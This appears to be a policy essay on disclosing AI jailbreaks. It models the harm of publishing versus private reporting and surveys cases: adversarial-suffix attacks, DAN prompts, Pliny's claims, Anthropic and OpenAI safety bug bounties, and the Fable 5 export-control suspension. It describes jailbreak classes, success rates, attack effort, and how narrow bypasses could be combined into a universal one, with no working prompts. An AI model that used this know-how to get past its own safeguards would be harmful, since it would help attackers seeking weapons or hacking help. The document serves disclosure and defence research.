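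Someone who finds a bypass can also choose an option between publishing everything and telling only the developer. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the whole range of options, including releasing results without code or circulating tools only among researchers.

### Whose knowledge counts?

*q* is probably the hardest of the four numbers to estimate, and it matters outside software and AI too. In counterterrorism, Shapiro and Siegel studied whether a government should publish weaknesses in, for example, its nuclear power plants. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Shapiro and Siegel found that the answer depends on how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already and on how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

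A finder can easily overestimate *q* by thinking only of the most capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service may well know about a jailbreak already, but it is one of many possible users. Suppose that skilled attackers would cause 2 of the 10 units of monthly harm and have a 90% chance of already knowing, while amateurs would cause the other 8 and have a 10% chance. The expected harm under a private report is (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8) × 2, or 5.2, which is almost the same as the 5 expected from publishing. A finder who assumed that all attackers were as well informed as the skilled group would have estimated the harm under a private report at 18 and decided to publish.

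Bounty programmes provide a little evidence about *q*. 0DIN wrote that it already had 11 jailbreaks when a single bypass of Fable 5 made headlines in June 2026, and that it expected more once the model returned. 0DIN's business depends on finding jailbreaks, and we can't tell from the total how serious any of them were. Still, the total suggests that several people can privately hold bypasses while the public discusses only one. But people who sell to a bounty programme aren't the attackers in the test, and 11 different jailbreaks in one collection don't prove that anyone else has any particular one.

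### Who uses jailbreaks?

Attackers do use jailbreaks, including for serious purposes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks to troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said without qualification that they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks in attacks.

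*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A "pentest", or penetration test, is an attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission, though the same methods work just as well without it.

These cases show that *h* is not always close to zero. They are much weaker evidence that publication is to blame, because an attacker may have written the jailbreak, bought it, learned it from a colleague or copied it from a researcher's post. Training courses and commercial tools make the source even harder to trace, and they also show how attackers can widen the Goldilocks zone by themselves. One person who understands jailbreaks can teach many people who don't, or sell them a product that handles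 the difficult part. A finder who publishes only the class of technique, trusting that most attackers lack the skill to apply it, should allow for such teaching and tools.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gathered more systematic evidence in *"Do Anything Now"*, a study of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The people behind 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models of the period, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

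That last number suggests that publication doesn't always bring a quick repair. If a prompt still worked eight months after somebody posted it, *a* was at least eight months in that case. Posting a jailbreak on a forum doesn't ensure that the developer knows about it, so OpenAI may not have noticed the prompt among hundreds of others. Or it may not have thought the prompt dangerous enough to fix quickly.

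The study is now mostly useful as history, because chatbots in 2023 depended mainly on refusal training, without the classifiers that protect today's best-guarded models, and were much less helpful to a terrorist or a hacker. In a later test of commercial AI products, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that DAN prompts had become less successful. But all the products were still open to some kind of jailbreak, and one app remained vulnerable to an older, well-known attack that can extract a model's training data, so years of publicity had evidently helped some companies more than others.

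### Does publication bring a fix?

Private reports have sometimes been enough to get a bypass fixed. Willison quotes researchers who found a way to extract the hidden reasoning of commercial models, the working notes that companies don't show to users. This is a bypass in the broad sense, though it doesn't produce dangerous instructions. The researchers reported it to all the affected providers, who all acknowledged the report, and afterwards the same attacks no longer worked for the researchers. Their paper, published after the repair, still includes long extracts from the reasoning, so other researchers lost very little from the delay.

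OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol shows a limit of private reporting. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced the attacks that testers reported and took measures against them. The private reports did lead the developer to act, but UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks, so an attacker of similar ability could presumably have done the same. In terms of the test, a short *b* for one prompt offers little protection if attackers can use a different prompt the next day.

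Other private reports have no visible effect. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the company sent only an automated message. A finder who gets that response may reasonably wonder whether publicity would have worked better.

Some jailbreaks have also become public through the established channel for reporting software vulnerabilities. CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (30 January 2025) described a jailbreak nicknamed "Time Bandit". The note named the affected model, explained the class of technique and gave the problem a reference number, much as CERT/CC would for a flaw in other software. It is a useful precedent for publishing some levels of detail through a neutral organisation, but by itself it can't show whether OpenAI moved faster because CERT/CC was going to publish.

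None of these cases shows what would have happened if the finder had chosen differently. In software, Arora and colleagues could compare how quickly vendors fixed flaws before and after publication, across many flaws. The same comparison for jailbreaks would require the dates of report, publication and repair for a large number of them, including those that never became public. Developers hold most of these dates and change hosted models without announcing it, and confidentiality terms keep many reports private.

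Even with the dates, a simple comparison of published and unpublished jailbreaks could mislead. People who find jailbreaks often publish them because the developer neglected a report, which would make publication look less effective than it is. Severe jailbreaks attract both publicity and the developer's attention, which would make publication look more effective than it is. A fairer comparison would need jailbreaks of similar severity, reported to the same developer at about the same time, where something unrelated to the flaw determined which ones became public.

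Until such evidence exists for jailbreaks, a finder has to guess at *a* and *b*. Publicity seems likely to speed up a developer who can fix the problem but has been slow to start. There is much less reason to expect this of a developer who is already working on the problem or has no idea how to solve it.

### What Zou and colleagues chose

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues released *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, one of the best-known papers on jailbreaks. They automated the search for text strings that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They developed the strings on open-weight models, and many also worked on commercial ones. The success rate was about 88% on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2.

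The team gave preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, then published the paper with its code. They justified full publication by saying that the method was easy to implement, that similar methods had already appeared in the literature, and that any determined team would eventually discover it. The first and third reasons amount to claims that *q* was high or soon would be. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard arguments like the second, because every paper can point to an earlier one.

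Advance notice gave the developers a chance to block the strings in the paper, but it could do little about this class of attack, since anyone with the code could generate new strings. In that respect the code was more dangerous than any single prompt, and it brought people with modest technical skill into the Goldilocks zone. Almost three years later, during the suspension of Fable 5, Willison (2026) still wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack, and cited its work on classifiers as relevant.

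With hindsight, the decision looks right. The models of 2023 could give attackers little help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and the paper gave academics a precise problem and a tool for testing defences. Releasing similar code that reliably worked on Fable 5 would be much harder to justify. The argument that any determined team would discover the method would be weaker for a model that hundreds of expert-designed attacks had failed to break, and the harm in the meantime could be far greater.

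### Pliny's usual practice, and an exception

The well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator usually posts results straight away. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Pliny soon claimed to have "liberated" it, according to SecurityWeek. Pliny posted examples that appeared to show the model giving harmful help with hacking and chemistry, and later posted what was supposedly its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins.

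In this case, immediate public posting exposed the evidence to attackers without settling whether the bypass worked. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that the examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, and it never confirmed that the system prompt was genuine. Most readers couldn't judge for themselves, because an answer about chemistry can look alarming and contain nothing beyond a textbook, and only an expert can tell whether it would help somebody make a weapon.

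On 24 July 2026 Pliny did the opposite and withheld a technique that Pliny claimed was universal. This was sensible if the claim was true, because a technique that defeats the best-guarded models is probably rare, so *q* is low, and copycats could do a lot of damage with it. But withholding the technique also kept the claim from being tested, which would be convenient for Pliny if it was false. Outsiders can't tell whether the claim is true unless Pliny releases the technique or someone independent tries it.

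Withholding a technique from the public is also different from reporting it to the developer. The private option in the test leads to a fix after *b* months, but a finder who tells nobody leaves the gap open until the developer finds it independently. In the original example, with a 10% chance that attackers already know, silence leads to 1 unit of harm a month. After two months, the total equals the harm from a private report, and after five it equals the harm from publishing everything on the first day.

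## What have safety bug bounties shown?

Safety bug bounties pay people who find bypasses to report them privately instead of keeping them secret. They also produce figures on how many people tried to break a safeguard, how long they spent and how far they got. These are some of the best available evidence on how soon someone else would find a bypass, but they are easy to misread.

### Ten questions, 183 testers

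In the summer of 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards. About 800 people applied, and Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of them based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked at least three.

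The testers attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers. They had to find one jailbreak that drew out answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team scored these answers against a list of key points from an unprotected model's answers to the same questions. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the unprotected model's average score. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

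Participants sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. Anthropic still paid $95,000 because the reward rose with the number of questions answered.

Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is conservative. The team's mean estimate, based on usage logs and the testers' own accounts, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The greater reason for caution is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's own chat service, which made it far too strict to sell and also much easier to defend. On the other hand, many of the best-scoring reports had mostly exploited the scoring, for instance with very long answers that accumulated points.

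Four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest. No single report had passing answers to all the questions, but the reports together did. If each finder had published a narrow jailbreak, judging it harmless enough by itself, readers could have combined them into something close to a universal jailbreak. Publishing the counts, as Sharma and colleagues did, doesn't carry this risk.

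### A week in public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version of its safety filter, which had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The company offered no prize at first, but on 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because its finder had to supply parts of an answer. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic. The four shared $55,000. The money may have attracted better testers, or people may have needed the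 time.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count may leave out everyone who failed it.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas somebody making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained them.

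Three days after the challenge ended, Anthropic published the result and the general types of techniques that had worked. This carried little risk because no product depended on those classifiers yet. A developer that tests a safeguard before relying on it can be much more open about its failures.

The private bounty and the public challenge are easy to confuse. In January 2026 Anthropic summarised its early testing as a bug bounty that produced one universal jailbreak. That result fits the public challenge, since the earlier private bounty had produced none.

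### What later testers found

Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for an invitation-only round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran until 18 May. Participants then moved to a programme on Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues report tests of classifiers on both models, probably from these programmes. Those tests make the first bounty's result look less reassuring.

| What testers attacked | Effort | Jailbreaks that answered every question | Finders' own time |
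|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 4,720 hours | None | |
| Public demonstration | About 3,700 hours | One, plus one borderline | Within a week |
| Separate input and output classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 attempts | Four | 27 hours on average |
| One classifier for the whole exchange on Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 attempts | One | 100 hours |
| Two classifiers in sequence on Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 attempts | None in the bounty | |
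| Probe and classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 attempts, 1,736 hours | None | |

The standard in this table is half the detail an unprotected model gives. The questions and rewards changed between some of the tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Attacks on Anthropic's separate question and answer classifiers led it to build one that reads both together. That redesign is the best evidence that a bounty can help a developer fix a class of weaknesses, not only block the reported prompts. Anthropic described the weakness publicly after it had a better design, which seems the right order.

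Outside experts broke the two-classifier system, although its paid testers couldn't. If Anthropic had published only the bounty result, readers would have thought the system was stronger than the company knew it to be.

The count of "none" also excludes the one high-risk attack on the newest system, which took 30 hours to find and got the system to answer at least six of the eight questions. The attack doesn't count as universal, but it would be enough for a criminal who needed only those six answers.

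Before Fable 5's launch in June 2026, testers in another external bounty spent over 1,000 hours on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 draws on that bounty, UK AISI's tests and the company's own attacks, and calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That qualification is needed because UK AISI's testers got a jailbreak working on multi-step tasks in about two days. After the model was suspended and then restored, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of the released version.

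Someone testing Fable 5 may also mistake another model's alarming answer for a bypass, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when Fable 5's cyber classifiers detect a risky request. When a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5 just after its release, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the examples hadn't come from Fable and that the others contained only general, public information. A private report would have let the researcher and Anthropic check this before the claim became public.

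### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology. The one for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks, offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes, with testing from 16 September 2025, and required that the prompt not trigger the company's moderation.

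OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the number of questions to five. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a coding application. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made this a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. Entrants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

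Halving the number of questions from ten to five can roughly triple a prompt's chance of success. A prompt that gets an answer to each question 80% of the time, independently, would clear all ten in one run about 11% of the time and all five about 33% of the time. A success against GPT-5.5 would therefore be weaker evidence of a reliable bypass than a success against GPT-5 under the older rules, and a failure would be stronger evidence against one.

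The July announcement gave no number of entrants, hours or successes for GPT-5.5. Without those figures, the higher reward firmly establishes only what OpenAI is willing to pay. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had claimed the $25,000, or because somebody had and it wanted to attract more people like that.

Unlike Anthropic's early testers, these entrants attack a model that the public already uses. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says the aim is to learn whether a universal jailbreak still exists after deployment and to fix it quickly. That is a good reason to keep a working prompt private until the flaw is fixed. Publishing how many people tried, how many hours they spent and how many succeeded would help customers judge the safeguard and would give an attacker almost no help.

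### Six hours for an expert team

The same system card describes UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model worked as an agent.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration error in the version it gave UK AISI kept the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. This shows that those known attacks had stopped working, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks nobody had tried yet.

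Outside testers of GPT-5.5 had quite different access, so their results measure different things. UK AISI received a version representative of the launch model and one with fewer refusals for measuring its hacking ability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the model's abilities with the biological filters switched off. It did not systematically test for jailbreaks, so the model's good behaviour in its conversations is little evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker. Expert testers of the biological safeguards got past the model's own training, but OpenAI says a classifier identified the important attacks. Bounty entrants tested the released model with all of its safeguards.

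OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost over $1 million, more than 20 times the top bounty reward. According to Penligent's account of the system card, testers at UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks before launch. These worked on long agent tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar methods.

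The institute's times vary widely with the subject and the model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies, who works at UK AISI, also described an increase from ten minutes to seven hours between models released six months apart, a factor of 42, which is close to the factor of 40 that UK AISI reported. Models that scored higher on tests of general ability were hardly any harder to jailbreak, so developers seem to get better safeguards by working on them and can't rely on greater general ability to improve them.

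The six hours at UK AISI and the 3,000 fruitless hours in a bounty measure different things, so they don't conflict. The first figure covers only the time of a team that succeeded, while the second adds up every participant's time, including that of people who made no progress. Counted the second way, the public challenge took 3,700 hours to produce one universal jailbreak, although the winning pair had at most a week. UK AISI and the bounty also tested different models and subjects.

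OpenAI's system card disclosed that a bypass of GPT-5.5 existed, how widely it worked and how long it took to develop, but left out the technique. That was about the right amount to publish while the fix was still unverified, because publishing the prompt would mainly have helped people who couldn't find a bypass themselves.

### What no success in 3,000 hours means

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is exp(−*λT*), as with rediscovery.

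We can ask how high the rate could be before a run of failures became very surprising. Setting the chance to 5% gives *λT* = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the rate is:

*λ* = 3/*T*

Testers found no universal jailbreak. If the true rate were above one per 1,000 hours, they would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 hours. With the mean estimate of 4,720 hours, this upper bound falls to about one per 1,600 hours. The newest classifiers are probably stronger, but their null result is weaker evidence. Testers spent less time on them, so the upper bound is higher, at one per 580 hours.

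The first bounty and the public challenge could also have had different results by luck alone, even if the two systems were equally hard to break. At the public challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour bounty would find none about 44% of the time.

A low discovery rate per hour also doesn't mean that a jailbreak will stay undiscovered for long. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, 1,000 people who each spent ten hours attacking a released model would find ten on average. The Fable 5 bounty involved over 1,000 hours of testing, so even if testers had found no universal jailbreak, that would have ruled out only rates above about three per 1,000 hours.

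A developer's null result does not prove that nobody else has the bypass, so a finder deciding whether to wait for a repair cannot rule that out. But the result makes rapid rediscovery less likely, especially if few skilled people are attacking the model, and this favours a private report.

### Whose hours?

The calculation treats every hour as equally productive, which is false. If experts contributed 5% of the 3,000 hours and nobody else had a realistic chance, the bounty contained only 150 useful hours, and the upper bound on the experts' success rate is one universal jailbreak per 50 hours. If experts contributed 1%, the bound is one per ten hours, so the null result would be compatible with an expert succeeding in little more than a working day.

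The testing hours in the first bounty were also divided among many people, with each active tester spending about 26 hours on average. In the later tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the people who found universal jailbreaks needed 27 hours. Many testers in the first bounty may therefore have stopped at about the point where a good tester would begin to succeed, and many probably spent their first hours trying the same familiar tricks as everyone else.

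Pay affects how long people keep testing. The first bounty paid about $20 per hour of testing, and the public challenge about $15. A specialist who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere has no financial reason to spend more than 150 hours on a guaranteed reward of $15,000. OpenAI's $25,000 was only for the first success. If the specialist had a one-in-five chance of winning it, that limit would fall to 50 hours. An unclaimed prize is good evidence that a jailbreak isn't cheap to find, but it can't show how well the safeguard would hold up against someone willing to spend $1 million.

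The access given to bounty entrants can make them more or less effective than real attackers. Anthropic told its first testers how the system was built and which of their answers had passed, so a failure to find a bypass was stronger evidence that the system was secure. But the testers could attack only a chatbot, using a fixed set of questions, whereas criminals can choose both the product and the questions.

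Refusals and bans also complicate the comparison. OpenAI assumes in its threat model for biology that an attacker needs repeated help over many steps, so frequent refusals or a closed account would seriously hinder them. Entrants can learn faster than an ordinary attacker if a bounty lets them trigger the classifiers without losing access, but if it doesn't, an honest entrant with one account may give up sooner than a criminal with 50 stolen ones. A developer that publishes the hours should say which rule applied, so that readers can tell whether the figure overstates or understates the difficulty of an attack.

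### After the bounty ends

A bounty tests one version of a safeguard for a limited time. Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier for Fable 5 after the June report and a new biology classifier in August, so testing before launch is weaker evidence about the filters people face now. Attackers also learn new techniques. For these reasons, it was sensible for OpenAI to make its biology bounty permanent and to keep searching automatically for bypasses after launch.

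The people who enter a bounty aren't a random sample of those who might attack the model. Anthropic screened its first applicants for ethical judgement. That is a reasonable precaution when inviting strangers to work on weapons questions, but it tends to exclude the people the safeguard is meant to stop. More than half of those invited never became active. Others may stay away because they want to publish their work or would rather use a jailbreak than report it.

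Secrecy can distort the public record even when everyone behaves honestly within each programme. Suppose a developer runs five bounties, each of which would find one universal jailbreak on average. Each has a 37% chance of finding none, and the chance that at least one of the five finds none is about 90%. A developer that published only its best result would therefore nearly always be able to report a bounty that found no universal jailbreak.

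Anthropic has published several of its failures, including jailbreaks that its bounty testers missed and outside experts later found. Developers can make selective reporting harder by announcing each programme beforehand and committing to publish the numbers of entrants, hours and successes afterwards. OpenAI announced the terms of its biology bounties publicly, so outsiders at least know which results to ask for.

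## How severe is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

The organiser of a bounty decides what counts as a success before testing starts. There was no similar agreed standard for bypasses reported by outsiders in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a report on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but the government considered it serious enough for export controls, and the model went offline for more than two weeks.

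### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. US officials heard about this within days, and CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

The White House sent Anthropic a letter at about 5:30 pm Eastern time on 12 June placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including citizens of allied countries and people living in the United States, so they affected many of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably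 check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

### What had Amazon found?

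The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. In CNAS's account, the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the government had a straightforward concern that if people can jailbreak a leading model into helping with cyberattacks, the wrong people could too. This argument is about what people might later obtain with the technique, so it could be right even if Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing dangerous.

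Anthropic at first called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak for which it had seen only verbal evidence. It later tested weaker models on the same material and reports that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

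Anthropic also showed the report privately to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She gave it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 repaired the code, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

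Anthropic's "demonstration" and Moussouris's "test" could easily be the same script. A programmer can check a repair by attacking the repaired program and confirming that the attack fails, but the same attack would succeed against an unrepaired copy. Anthropic's later list of what Fable 5 should and shouldn't do classes fixing known flaws as harmless and exploit development as a high-risk use that its classifiers should block. Anthropic assigned the whole report to its safety margin of probably harmless requests, which seems right for the repairs but less clearly right for the exploit.

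Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about how much the technique could unlock. Some of the flaws were already public and the researchers had planted the others, so they may have been easy enough for many models to find. Measuring what the technique could unlock would require trying it on code with difficult, unpublished flaws and counting how many Fable 5 found that weaker models missed. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

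Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was about half right. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique almost every time, but it also interferes with ordinary coding work, as she had warned.

### Everyone had a stake

Anthropic had an obvious reason to call the finding minor. Its newest product was offline, and Fortune (2026) put the company's private valuation at roughly $1 trillion. Amazon's position was more complicated because it both sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and builds its own models. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reported that it was unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request, though a Politico source suggested that officials had asked for feedback on the model.

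Officials can expect more blame for ignoring a real warning than for overreacting to a false one, so they had a reason to assume the worst. Moussouris runs a company that helps others handle vulnerability reports, and Anthropic chose her as a reader. But she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so attacking the order in public wasn't obviously good for her. She already had firm views on the subject, having spent years renegotiating the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement whose 2013 wording had accidentally restricted the reporting of software flaws.

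The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. This account is hard to reconcile with a refusal to fix the problem, unless Anthropic knew about the technical finding but not how seriously officials took it.

Almost nobody in the public debate had seen the evidence. Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert to have read the report. She and other security professionals, who had not read it, signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. The others may well have been right, but they relied on her account and their general knowledge of such tools. A summary of which flaws the model had found, and which other models could find them,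 would have given these experts most of what they needed without giving attackers the prompts.

### Four axes and a total

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The company is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and hopes developers and governments will use it to discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes.

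| Axis | What the rater asks | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Help they could get elsewhere | Expert-level work, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of task does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
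| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | A technique that is public or nearly as easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak would score high for capability gain but low for ease if it produced work that an elite hacker would value but took a prompting expert days to operate. Unreliable answers reduce capability gain. If only one in ten of the flaws that a model reports is real, the attacker needs the same expertise to tell which one that the model was supposed to replace.

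The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the multiple were five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

Adding scores makes sense on this scale, which Anthropic calls logarithmic in spirit. If one jailbreak helps attackers twice as much as another and works on three times as many targets, it might do about six times as much harm. Because log 2 + log 3 = log 6, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. But if a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the harm should be zero however many targets it works on, and a sum would not show this. The draft therefore has a separate rule that if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

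Raters may use their judgement to raise the severity level above the one the total gives, but not to lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous by itself, because the flaw will take a long time to fix, or because the jailbreak combines with other unfixed ones in a way that makes all of them worse. The rule prevents a developer from arguing down an embarrassing result. However, the developer can still score an axis too low, and a zero for capability gain ends the process before anyone can raise the level.

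Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, since weaker models could do the same. An official who expected the technique to work on harder code would credit it with at least some capability gain and might rate it much higher. The scale would have been useful in June for showing both sides exactly where they disagreed, though they would still have needed an experiment to settle it.

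Anthropic proposes to match its response to the severity of the jailbreak, and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe class, it promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. That is a very high threshold, and most people who find a jailbreak will want to know what happens to a report rated CJS-2.

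### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic's draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging library that a huge number of programs use. In the draft's hypothetical example, somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find it, would have given attackers a way into computers all over the world, and the draft rates it as more severe than the same jailbreak today. Today the attacker would learn about a famous flaw that every scanner detects, so the capability gain and the severity level would both be zero. The rating drops because other tools have improved, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

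A jailbreak's harm should be measured by how much it adds to the help attackers can already get, because help they can get anyway does little damage. Every score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the rater compared. Once a jailbreak has dropped to CJS-0, its finder has much less reason to keep withholding the prompt, unless it also works on a newer, more capable model.

Comparing a jailbroken model with its rivals can understate the jailbreak's severity. Suppose two developers release equally capable models in the same week, and the same prompt jailbreaks both. Each developer could argue that attackers can get the same help from the other's model, so both would score the jailbreak at zero, even though neither model would provide that help if both filters worked. The draft's description of existing tools leaves open whether a rival model counts if it helps only after a jailbreak.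 It would be better to count only the help that rival models give without a jailbreak, along with the help available from open-weight models that anyone can strip of their safeguards.

### Publishing a jailbreak raises its score

Discoverability creates a different problem for a finder who uses the scale to decide what to publish, because publishing a jailbreak makes it more severe by definition. A public technique gets the full score on this axis, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

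Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and a jailbreak scores 2 on each of the first three. While a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, the total is 6. If the reporter posts it online, the total rises to 10, although neither the model nor the prompt has changed.

This is a reasonable measure of present danger, because more people can use a public prompt, and many of them could never have found it themselves. But a finder can't decide whether to withhold a jailbreak just from its severity, because its severity depends partly on that decision. It would be better to score the jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if it were public. The difference is a rough measure of how much publication would help attackers. It doesn't include the benefit to defenders, which the scale doesn't try to measure.

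The rule could also reward the wrong behaviour. If a developer used the score to decide which reports to handle first, a careful finder who kept quiet would wait longer than a careless one who posted everything. A finder whose report the developer had ignored could raise its priority by publishing it. The developer could then blame the publication, with some justification, for making the jailbreak dangerous.

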